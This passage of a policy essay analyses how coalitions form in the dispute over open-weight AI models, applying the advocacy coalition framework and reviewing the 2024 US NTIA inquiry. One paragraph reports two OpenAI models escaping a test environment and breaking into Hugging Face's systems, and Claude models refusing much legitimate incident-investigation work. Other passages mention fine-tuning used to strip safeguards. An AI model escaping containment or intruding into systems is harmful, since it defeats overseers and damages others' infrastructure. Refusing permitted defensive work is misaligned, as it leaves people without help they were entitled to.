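# How coalitions form and shift in the fight over open-weight AI models

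## What open-weight release is and who has a stake in it

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds to input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through a service. Companies, hobbyists, security researchers and governments have argued since 2019 over whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, and their alliances have changed several times.

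The weights are a set of large files. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and they take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (Willison, 2026). Anyone with enough disk space can copy them, and anyone with enough computing power can run the model without dealing with Moonshot.

Customers of a closed model send requests over the internet and get answers back, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can record what customers ask, cap their use, block their accounts or change the model version without notice. It has none of these powers over someone who runs the weights independently. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) list what people gain by running a model on their own machines: their data stays private,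 the same version remains available permanently, and nobody restricts fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples to change how a model behaves. It can make a model better at legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

The largest open-weight models are expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Many users therefore rent machines from a cloud company. Smaller models run on a personal computer, and they improve quickly. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year, a result it lists in *Open-weight models*.

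### From closed service to full publication

AI model releases range from fully closed to fully open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides this range into six levels of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, uses seven.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
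| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
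| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

The first four rows are closed models. The OLMo example is not from the report but from *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who helped build it. People on every side of the dispute say "open source" when they mean the fifth row, although the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of the term, also asks for information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none supplied this information.

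Openness also depends on the licence, because someone can have a model's weights without the right to use them commercially. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both borrowed from software, let users modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the licence notice. Other developers write their own terms. Lambert sorts the extra conditions into revenue thresholds, branding requirements and restrictions on use, and adds that many are untested in court. Meta's Llama licence, the best-known case, requires a separate agreement above 700 million monthly users and bars use in critical infrastructure, and the Open Source Initiative has said that it fails the definition on several counts, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

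Kimi K3 shows how precisely a developer can target such a clause. Any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Companies that use K3 internally do not have to. The Chinese business site Huxiu noted in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) that a startup earning $19 million a year entirely from model access falls outside the rule, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue may fall under it on its first day of serving K3. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud reseller exceeds it.

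Licence terms also change quickly. In December 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) described Chinese developers as moving towards more permissive licences. By August 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba had put revenue thresholds on their flagship models, though Alibaba kept a smaller model under Apache 2.0. MiniMax loosened its terms, replacing a complete ban on commercial use with a $20 million threshold. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for its V4-Pro model and instead raised the peak price of its own API by 350%.

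### Recall and independence

One fact driving the dispute is that a developer can neither recall published weights nor watch what people do with them. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which stops casual users, but copies survive on private disks and other servers. A developer that keeps a model closed, by contrast, can still release it later. Tse, Galeev and colleagues write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that after release the developer cannot see patterns of abuse, trace an incident to its source or push out a repair. The only remaining safeguard is the safety training in the weights, which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo. Their account is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind it is Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk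 Management* (2026) counts thousands of text models that users have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Open weights also make their users independent of the developer. The open side's favourite illustration is an incident from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's Claude models to help investigate, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an attack and carrying one out. The staff then made progress with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that Nvidia had compressed, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts. This is a single case,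 and the account comes from a company whose business depends on open models. Still, it exposed a real dependence, because a closed developer's safety rules limited how the victim of an attack could use its models to respond.

Developers can't provide the benefits of open weights without the risks, because both come from giving up control of the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open weights with distributing power and removing single points of failure, but warns that people can use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. It is still debatable how much danger a given release adds to what people can already do, known as its marginal risk, and whether the independence users gain is worth it. Developers don't have complete control over closed models either. Tse and colleagues point out that customers have used fine-tuning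 services to override the safeguards of models that never left the developer's servers.

### Who gains and who loses

Hobbyists get models that cost nothing to use, work offline and never disappear. The people who write tools for them, such as programs that compress a model or run it on a laptop, have no product unless somebody publishes weights. Neither group can afford to train large models, so both depend on companies to release them. When Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, after years of open Llama models, many developers saw it as a loss, according to Osmani, a software engineer who collected their reactions. Few hobbyists could run a model as large as K3 at home, so a rule confined to the largest models would affect them indirectly, by cutting off the supply of small models that companies train on the outputs of large ones.

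Startups and other businesses care mostly about price and control of data. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes early restrictions, cites a study in which closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. It also reports that open models, some of them Chinese, account for about a quarter of AI use at the telecoms company AT&T, which expects the share to reach 80%. Such companies seldom want closed models to fail. In a developer survey that Mozilla published, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The survey also found that open models reached production less often, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla attributes to weaker tooling. Startups that build products on other people's weights want free models to be as good as possible, while those that publish their own weights, such as Mistral in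 France or Reflection in the United States, have to find a way to make money from them.

Chip companies profit when more people run more models, whoever made them. NVIDIA offers Kimi K3 to developers on its trial service and also publishes its own Nemotron models. Cloud companies gain models to rent out, but licences can limit what they earn. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, reported that K3's publisher, Moonshot, was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and was asking for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. Cloud companies and publishers therefore both want governments to leave open weights alone, but they disagree over how to split the revenue. Amazon and Google, which are among the largest hosts, have a further conflict because they also sell access to their own models.

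Labs publish weights for several reasons. Meinhardt and colleagues found that researchers at Chinese labs see publication as a way to gain standing in the world's AI community, and that the success of permissive releases puts pressure on rivals to follow. Lambert adds a commercial motive from the software industry, where a company gains when the goods that customers use alongside its product become cheaper. Open models could serve that purpose for a company that sells advertising or chips. Meta's conduct suggests that a lab's motives can change. Muse Spark began primarily as an in-house tool, according to Fortune (2026). Four months later Meta published a family of small open-weight models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a 6,500-word essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). That argument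 also fits Meta's commercial interest, because light rules for open models would give it an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, as TechCentral.ie observed.

Labs that keep their weights private rely on control of their models for both safety and income. They can monitor use, ban abusers, fix faults for every customer at once and charge for each request. Free models of similar quality threaten that income. They also prompt complaints about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation by competitors, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a closed lab's case for caution rests on safety and how much on revenue, because both concerns lead to the same policy. Some of these labs also release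 open weights. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google keeps its Gemini models closed but releases the smaller Gemma models under Apache 2.0.

Security researchers who defend computer networks want capable models that they can run privately and that will not refuse to examine an exploit, and so do attackers. Biosecurity researchers have less to gain from unrestricted release and more to fear from an irreversible error. Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards, according to BISI's commentary *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*. Yet even researchers who fear release need weights for their own work. To find out what an attacker could extract from a model, a tester has to fine-tune it for harm and measure the result, and Tse and colleagues hold that such audits require full access to the weights.

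National-security officials have two conflicting aims. They want to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries, which is a reason not to publish American weights, but they also want the rest of the world to build on American technology, which is a reason to publish them. Chinese models make the conflict worse. American Action Forum lists concerns about US companies using them, including data privacy, dependence on a rival's models and Chinese influence over technical standards. It adds that government organisations are among the growing number of users of open models.

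### The position in late 2026

Chinese developers lead among open-weight models. Mozilla reported that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many different models. The figures cover only its traffic, and nobody can count what people run on their own machines.

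The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily over the years. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

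Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI put the average lag for the first months of 2026 at four months, and later estimated a lag of six to seven months for hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case open models are further behind the true frontier.

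## How the advocacy coalition framework explains alliances and policy change

Commercial stakes largely explain who wants companies to publish weights, but not why charities with nothing to sell join the dispute, or why some researchers who need open weights for their own work still want limits on them. The advocacy coalition framework explains these cases by shared beliefs. According to this theory, people with similar convictions about a problem work together, often for many years, to turn those convictions into policy.

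The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the framework in the 1980s. Textbooks of the time described policymaking as a series of stages, from setting an agenda to carrying out a law. In *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier (1994) offered their theory as an alternative that would identify the causes of policy change. They also wanted to give technical information a larger role than earlier theories had, which makes the framework a natural candidate for studying a dispute in which experts disagree about a risk.

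### Subsystems, beliefs and coalitions

The unit of study is the policy subsystem, which consists of one subject, one territory and everyone who regularly tries to influence policy there. Older accounts of American politics focused on legislative committees, interest groups and government agencies. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith added scientists, consultants, charities and journalists. Subsystems also overlap. For example, Weible and Nohrstedt note in *The advocacy coalition framework* that local water policy is part of regional and national water policy and also affects local transport. Similarly, Sacramento, Washington and Brussels each have their own subsystem for open weights, with different officials and rules, but many of the same companies take part in all three.

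Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith designed the framework to explain government programmes. A company can keep its next model closed without allies and without changing any public policy. The framework may help explain what the company tells legislators, but explaining why it releases or withholds a model has to start with its business plans.

People in a subsystem can't absorb all the information that reaches them, so they filter it through their existing beliefs. The framework sorts these beliefs into three levels. The examples below are illustrations, not quotations from anyone in the dispute.

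| Level | What it covers | A belief that favours publication | A belief that favours limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | General values that apply to every subject | Liberty matters more than security | Security matters more than liberty |
| Policy core | The main problem, its cause and who should decide | The main danger is that a few companies will control AI, so developers should be free to publish weights | The main danger is misuse that nobody can reverse, so governments should have a say before publication |
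| Secondary | Instruments, thresholds and details | If the law requires testing, it should cover only the most expensive models | The law should require testing by an outside body, not by the developer |

Deep core beliefs change the least, and secondary beliefs change most easily. Policy core beliefs hold coalitions together because they are specific enough to distinguish allies from opponents and broad enough to matter to everyone in the subsystem.

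The line between policy core and secondary beliefs is hard to draw. The view that governments should never restrict downloads concerns an instrument, which would make it secondary. But it affects everyone in the subsystem and has divided them for years, and Sabatier accepted that such preferences could count as policy core. Garic and Leifeld (2025), in *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, cite his 1998 passage on this as a reason for not separating the two levels in their study. The classification affects any test of the framework, because an analyst who calls beliefs secondary only after seeing them change will always find that secondary beliefs change first.

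An advocacy coalition needs shared policy core beliefs and significant coordination. Coordination ranges from making and carrying out joint plans, which is the strong form, to weak forms such as exchanging information or adjusting a campaign to suit an ally's. Two organisations that independently want the same outcome are not a coalition, and neither are two that sign the same statement for incompatible reasons. Most subsystems that researchers have studied contain one to five coalitions. In some, one coalition has dominated for long periods because its opponents were absent or disorganised.

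Coalitions compete with six resources: legal authority, public opinion, information, money, skilful leadership and supporters they can mobilise. A coalition gains legal authority when its members include officials who can make the decision. In the dispute over open weights, large companies bring money, testing organisations bring information, and software developers are the supporters most likely to write to a legislator about a bill. Weible and Nohrstedt acknowledge that researchers had only recently begun to study how much these resources matter.

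Coalitions also draw strength from the devil shift, Sabatier and his colleagues' term for the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. People remember defeats better than victories, so they overestimate the side that beat them, and joining forces against it seems more urgent. An advocate of open weights might see every safety warning as a plot to crush competition, while an advocate of limits might see every open release as recklessness paid for by chip companies. Such suspicions can be correct. Closed labs, for example, do stand to gain from rules that restrict their free competitors. To show a devil shift, a researcher therefore needs a separate measure of the opponents' real influence and motives.

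Policy brokers care more about limiting conflict and finding a reasonable settlement than about victory for either side. A broker could be a legislator, a civil servant or an academic. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, job titles don't show who is a broker, so researchers have to identify brokers by what they do.

### The hypotheses

Weible and Nohrstedt list twelve hypotheses about coalitions, learning and policy change. The best known is that when policy core beliefs are in dispute, the line-up of allies and opponents stays fairly stable for about a decade. If this holds for open weights, most organisations that opposed limits early in the dispute should still oppose them years later, however the technology has changed. An organisation that switches sides counts against the hypothesis, but one that only moderates its demands does not.

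Another hypothesis in the framework is that actors give up secondary beliefs before they admit any weakness in their policy core beliefs. A group that wants limits on publication would therefore be expected to accept a higher threshold for those limits, or reporting in place of licensing, well before it concedes that open release is safe. Government agencies are also expected to take more moderate positions than their interest-group allies.

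Leaders of purposive groups are likely to be less free to change their stated beliefs than leaders of material groups. People join or fund a purposive group because they believe in its cause, so a leader who abandons the cause may lose them. Members of a material group, such as a trade association, judge its leaders by economic results and may not mind if the arguments change. In this dispute, companies are therefore likely to revise their public positions more often, and with less embarrassment, than AI safety charities or digital rights groups.

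Learning across coalitions is a lasting change of belief or strategy that comes from engaging with the other side's evidence. It should be most likely when conflict is moderate, because people spend their time on other subjects when there is little conflict and use evidence only to defend themselves when conflict is intense. Both sides also need enough technical skill to argue with each other, and a forum that follows professional norms and is prestigious enough to attract experts from both coalitions.

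People also learn more readily about problems with accepted data and theory. They learn more readily about nature than about society because natural processes allow controlled experiments and do not adapt to defeat a policy. The marginal risk of an open release involves both natural and social questions. A laboratory can measure whether a model without its safeguards helps a novice with a dangerous procedure, but no experiment can establish how many people would try it after a release or how they would adapt to new defences. The two sides are therefore likely to come closer to agreement on test results than on forecasts of harm. Evidence that changes neither coalition's views may still affect policy if it persuades a broker.

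The hypotheses about policy change separate major change, which alters the policy core of a government programme, from minor change, which alters its secondary parts. A government that moved from leaving publication to developers to requiring its own approval would have made a major change. Raising the threshold for that approval would be minor. Major change requires at least one of these:

- a shock from outside the subsystem, such as an election or a war
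- a shock inside it, such as an attack carried out with an open-weight model
- policy-oriented learning
- a negotiated agreement between coalitions

A shock alone does not change policy; a coalition has to use the opportunity with the resources it has. Shocks inside the subsystem lead to more argument about blame, which can weaken whichever coalition wrote the existing policy. Negotiation usually begins with a "hurting stalemate", in which both sides find the present situation unacceptable and have nowhere else to pursue their aims. That condition looks hard to meet for open weights, because a coalition that fails to persuade one government can try another.

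A higher level of government can also impose a change, as when Congress overrides a state law. Without such an intervention, the core of a programme should survive as long as the coalition that created it stays in power.

### What past studies found

Several reviews have examined the framework's many applications. Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier (1994) assessed six case studies, which covered Canadian education and American transport, telecommunications, water, environmental and energy policy. They judged that the cases generally supported the framework but that it needed several revisions. Weible, Sabatier and McQueen (2009) examined 80 applications from almost twenty years in *Themes and Variations*. They concluded that the hypotheses tended to hold, but that questions remained about why members defect from coalitions, how outside events lead to policy change and when opposing coalitions learn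 from each other. *There and Back Again*, by Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), catalogued 161 applications published between 2007 and 2014 by researchers from 25 countries. Environment and energy was the most common subject.

The evidence for the framework's individual hypotheses is uneven. Weible and Nohrstedt report that some studies found stable coalitions and others found members leaving. Learning inside a coalition tends to reinforce what its members already believe, and the evidence on learning between coalitions is mixed. One study of Danish pharmacy policy found that opponents had changed each other's secondary beliefs, as the framework predicts, but also their policy core beliefs, which the framework does not predict.

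The most detailed counts of policy change come from a review of 67 articles, summarised in Knowt's study notes *Policy Change*. The articles cover 148 policy processes, 131 of which ended in policy change. Many changes had more than one cause, so the first column of figures adds up to more than 131.

| Path to change | Changes in which it appeared | Changes in which it was the only path |
|---|---|---|
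| Shock from outside the subsystem | 78 | 20 |
| Learning | 73 | 16 |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 | 13 |
| Imposed by a higher level of government | 20 | 2 |
| Shock inside the subsystem | 13 | 1 |

In 81 of the 131 changes, a coalition that was out of power had mobilised, which fits the idea that someone has to exploit an opportunity. But the counts support the framework less strongly than they appear to. Only 17 of the 148 processes ended without a change, so the review provides little evidence of how often shocks have no effect. The hypothesis concerns major change, but the articles labelled only 28 changes as major. Eight changes had no identified path, and these could be counterexamples or the result of incomplete research. Only four of the 131 changes concerned science and technology, so any application to open weights is an interpretation that goes beyond the subjects the framework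 usually covers.

### Critics and replies

Dowding (2018), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, argues that the framework mostly describes how beliefs form and enter policy, that most of its hypotheses are relatively trivial, and that few have much empirical confirmation. Some of the hypotheses do seem trivial. One is that members of a coalition largely agree on policy core beliefs, which is already part of the definition of a coalition. The list of paths to major policy change has a similar weakness, because almost any decade includes an election, a scandal or some new evidence.

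Defenders of the framework can answer that its role is to supply a common vocabulary, and that the theories built on it have to make the risky predictions. Some of these theories do, and they would be wrong if coalitions broke up within a few years or if charities changed position as easily as companies. Dowding also considers detailed historical analysis of this sort vital to understanding policy change. For open weights, the useful tests are therefore whether such predictions hold and whether there is evidence that a particular shock or lesson led to a particular decision.

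Critics have also long argued that studies using the framework neglect self-interest. Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, respond by adding "material beliefs", which concern short-term benefits to an actor or its group, such as money or political influence. They studied policy between 2000 and 2021 on the roughly 1.6 million tonnes of Second World War munitions in German waters. Material beliefs at first helped to keep policy unchanged. Later, the pursuit of financial opportunities aligned with environmental goals, and companies and campaigners together supported systematic clearance.

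Their interviews and documents also cast doubt on the hypothesis about purposive groups. Organisations of both types found it hard to depart from beliefs of their own type and easier to depart from beliefs of the other type. By that logic, a chip company could freely start or stop arguing for freedom, but could hardly support a rule that cut its sales. A safety charity could adopt a commercial argument but not abandon its warnings. The evidence comes from a single case on a very different subject, but it suggests tracking which of a company's beliefs change as well as how often.

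### How young subsystems differ

Most of the hypotheses come from subsystems that had existed for decades. In a young subsystem, people are still working out what they think and who agrees with them. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) identify young subsystems by three signs: the issue or its framing is new, there is little or no policy on it, and it is unclear which level of government is responsible. If an older subsystem absorbs the new issue, its existing coalitions tend to carry over. If the issue produces its own subsystem, Ingold and colleagues expect fragmented beliefs and short-lived "coalitions of convenience".

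Ingold and colleagues surveyed organisations involved in three new Swiss issues: fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel (22 organisations), food waste (47) and antibiotic resistance (37). They grouped the organisations once by policy core beliefs and again by the policy instruments they favoured, and the two groupings did not match. In the fracking case, grouping by core beliefs separated six green and left-wing organisations from the rest, while grouping by instruments separated four quite different organisations that opposed a ban.

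Coordination did not follow beliefs closely either. On antibiotics, five organisations, including the farmers' association and meat producers, strongly opposed market regulation. They reported 24% of the possible ties with organisations in the larger group, while that group's members reported only 16% of the possible ties with one another. The samples are small, and the study has no mature subsystem for comparison, so it can't show how much of this pattern is due to the subsystem being new.

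Garic and Leifeld describe how such a subsystem might mature. They coded statements about the response to COVID-19 in three British newspapers, using 523 statements from March 2020 and 1,631 from October and November. At first, most organisations formed one large network in search of solutions, while a few interest groups at the edges defended their own industries. The network then split over which solutions worked best, and its parts finally combined with compatible interest groups into two opposing coalitions. Newspapers tend to amplify conflict, and shared statements do not prove coordination. Still, the coalitions formed quickly, given that earlier research had suggested a subsystem can take up to a decade to mature.

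The fight over open weights began in 2019, so even its oldest alliances have not yet had a decade to prove stable. Its policy subsystems also differ in maturity. The European Union has had a law covering open models since 2024, whereas responsibility in the United States is still divided between the federal government and the states. Shifting alliances are therefore weaker evidence against the framework than they would be in an older dispute, but the dispute's short history can't excuse every failed prediction. If the framework is right, alliances should become more stable and beliefs more consistent as laws accumulate.

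### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is economic interest. On this account, each organisation supports the release policy that raises its income, and changes position when its business changes. Meta's move from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and then part of the way back, fits this explanation without any reference to belief. It fails where an organisation keeps defending a position that costs it money. It is also easy to stretch, because an analyst can nearly always find some interest that a position might serve. For the test to be fair, the analyst has to work out an organisation's interest before looking at its position.

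The economist Bruce Yandle called his more specific 1983 version "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors. The Baptists made the bans respectable, and the bootleggers had a motive to pay for them. For open weights, the theory predicts that safety charities and closed labs will support the same restrictions. It also applies to the other side, where advocates of academic freedom may be allied with chip companies. Such partners need not share policy core beliefs or even speak to each other. If the theory is right, the details of a rule should favour the commercial partner, and that partner should leave when the rule stops being profitable.

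Two other theories put more weight on timing and attention. *Theories of the Policy Process* (Nowlin, 2011) reviews both alongside the advocacy coalition framework. John Kingdon's 1984 multiple streams theory treats problems, proposals and political moods as streams that develop separately. Policy can change without stable coalitions, when the streams come together for a short time and an energetic advocate connects them. For open weights, this predicts that new rules will often be old proposals attached to the latest incident, and that a proposal may fail simply because it was not ready when the opportunity came.

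Punctuated equilibrium, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in the early 1990s, predicts long periods of small adjustments and occasional bursts of rapid change. A burst comes when public attention rises, the common image of an issue changes, or the decision moves to a different institution. Policy on open weights might therefore change abruptly without anyone in the existing coalitions changing their mind. This could happen if officials began to think of open weights as weapons rather than software, or if responsibility passed from a commerce department to a security agency.

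These theories can all be partly right about the same event. An incident might draw attention to open weights, revive an old proposal and give an existing coalition a chance to act, while a company profits from the result. The theories' predictions differ most when belief and interest conflict. Suppose a chip company and a digital rights group have campaigned together against a licensing rule, and the government then offers to exempt the company's largest customers. The company should keep opposing the rule if shared policy core beliefs held the two together, but accept the exemption and leave the campaign if money did.

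## From the LLaMA leak to the 2024 US inquiry on open weights

The dispute over open weights began among researchers in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the models for disinformation or fraudulent emails, so it released the larger ones over the next nine months, looking for misuse at each stage. OpenAI (2024) recalled that it saw no significant misuse, which gave it the confidence to publish the full model. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through an API. It said at the time that the income would help pay for its research and safety work, and that an API would let it respond more easily to abuse.

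Governments took no part in either decision, but they became involved in 2023, after Meta lost control of a model called LLaMA. Meta had offered the weights only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, but somebody soon leaked them and copies spread through file-sharing networks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recounts that two US senators then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with concerns about Meta's release strategy. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, so people with legal authority from both parties had now entered the dispute. Their letter did not change Meta's course. About six weeks later, in July 2023, the company published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

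### The public statements of 2023

Three public statements that year showed two camps beginning to form, although only one of the statements was about openness. In March the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, along with Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of three leading closed labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Neither statement included a call for limits on open weights.

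Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organised the reply. Its Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, published on October 31, argued that public scrutiny makes AI safer and that badly designed rules could concentrate power in a few companies. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning lab; and Julien Chaumond, a founder of Hugging Face.

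The lists of signatories seem to fit the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory. Heads of closed labs signed beside safety researchers, and people from Meta and Hugging Face signed beside academics and campaigners. But signing a statement takes little effort and does not prove coordination. The statements were also compatible, since someone can believe both that AI might cause human extinction and that publishing weights makes that outcome less likely.

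### The NTIA inquiry

President Biden had signed an executive order on AI the day before Mozilla's statement appeared. The order required the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and send the president recommendations. The task went to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy.

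The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples of such threats were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control.

NTIA requested comment on February 21, 2024, with a deadline five weeks later. One federal agency was now handling the subject, which removed some of the uncertainty about federal responsibility that is typical of a young policy subsystem. The inquiry also gave everyone with an interest in the subject a reason to state a position by the same date.

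NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments. The most complete survey of them is *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter article whose author gave all 332 to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus each estimated that about 80% broadly favoured open models. The author, who had submitted a comment and supports openness, did not check the estimates by hand and thought the true share was nearer 70%. It is clearer that almost all the organisations that wanted restrictions were nonprofits concerned with AI safety. The American Civil Liberties Union and the US Chamber of Commerce, which seldom agree on technology policy, both supported open models.

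The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises 31 comments. The Initiative advocates openness and chose the comments, so they illustrate the arguments but don't show how common each one was.

| Kind of commenter | Examples | Main position |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that publish weights | Meta, Databricks | American open models serve the national interest (Meta); allow open weights even at the frontier (Databricks) |
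| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Open models let startups compete and innovate |
| Trade associations | US Chamber of Commerce, BSA | Do not restrict open models on unproven fears |
| Digital rights and open knowledge groups | Wikimedia Foundation, Electronic Privacy Information Center | Openness spreads access to knowledge and allows independent scrutiny |
| Universities | Stanford, Princeton | Base policy on marginal risk |
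| Governance groups | The Future Society | Set risk categories and thresholds, but avoid rules that concentrate the market |

The open side therefore contained both material and purposive groups, which reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Some coordinated, as when Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, drafted a joint letter that the Open Source Initiative signed. For most of the others, the comments show agreement but not coordination.

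On the safety side, the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, conceded that current models probably could not cause a catastrophe and that outside researchers' need to study them was a reason to make them more open. But it wanted to set a precedent for later models, under which developers could publish weights only if they were confident that this would not cause significant harm.

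According to Hyperdimensional, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supported restrictions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz nevertheless warned NTIA about claims from AI companies that wanted to shield themselves from competition. This could be the devil shift, though closed labs may have argued differently in private or in other proceedings. OpenAI did propose that developers test for catastrophic risks before releasing any model, open or closed, that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create. That rule would not have applied to Meta's existing open models. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 series would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices.

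### Marginal risk, step by step

Six days after the inquiry opened, Kapoor and colleagues published a method for deciding how much danger open weights add. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI urged NTIA to adopt the same idea (Stanford HAI, 2024). Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla. The method adapts threat modelling, a standard practice in computer security, into six steps. The table gives the paper's February 2024 assessment, step by step, of automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws.

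| Step | Question | Answer for automated vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Individual hackers, small groups or states would search software for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, and they need to find only one flaw while defenders must find them all |
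| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Layers of security, early repairs and rewards for people who report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | The authors knew of no successful attack of this kind. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, but can't easily tell an attacker's search from a defender's |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can defences adapt? | Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems |
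| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions does the answer depend on? | Defenders keep access to the best tools and use them, and better models do not greatly favour attackers |

The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low. But for sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk and no good technical defence. Photo-editing software already made such images possible, but anyone can fine-tune an open image model on photographs of one person and share the model with people who have no skill. Users can easily remove the model's safeguards, and many of these models run on a phone. The same method led to both conclusions, so it does not automatically favour openness.

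They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six of the studies had skipped some steps. A 2023 paper on biological weapons, for example, had not compared a model's help with what people could find on the internet. A study with such gaps could still be right, they noted, but it could not establish a marginal risk by itself.

### The decision of July 2024

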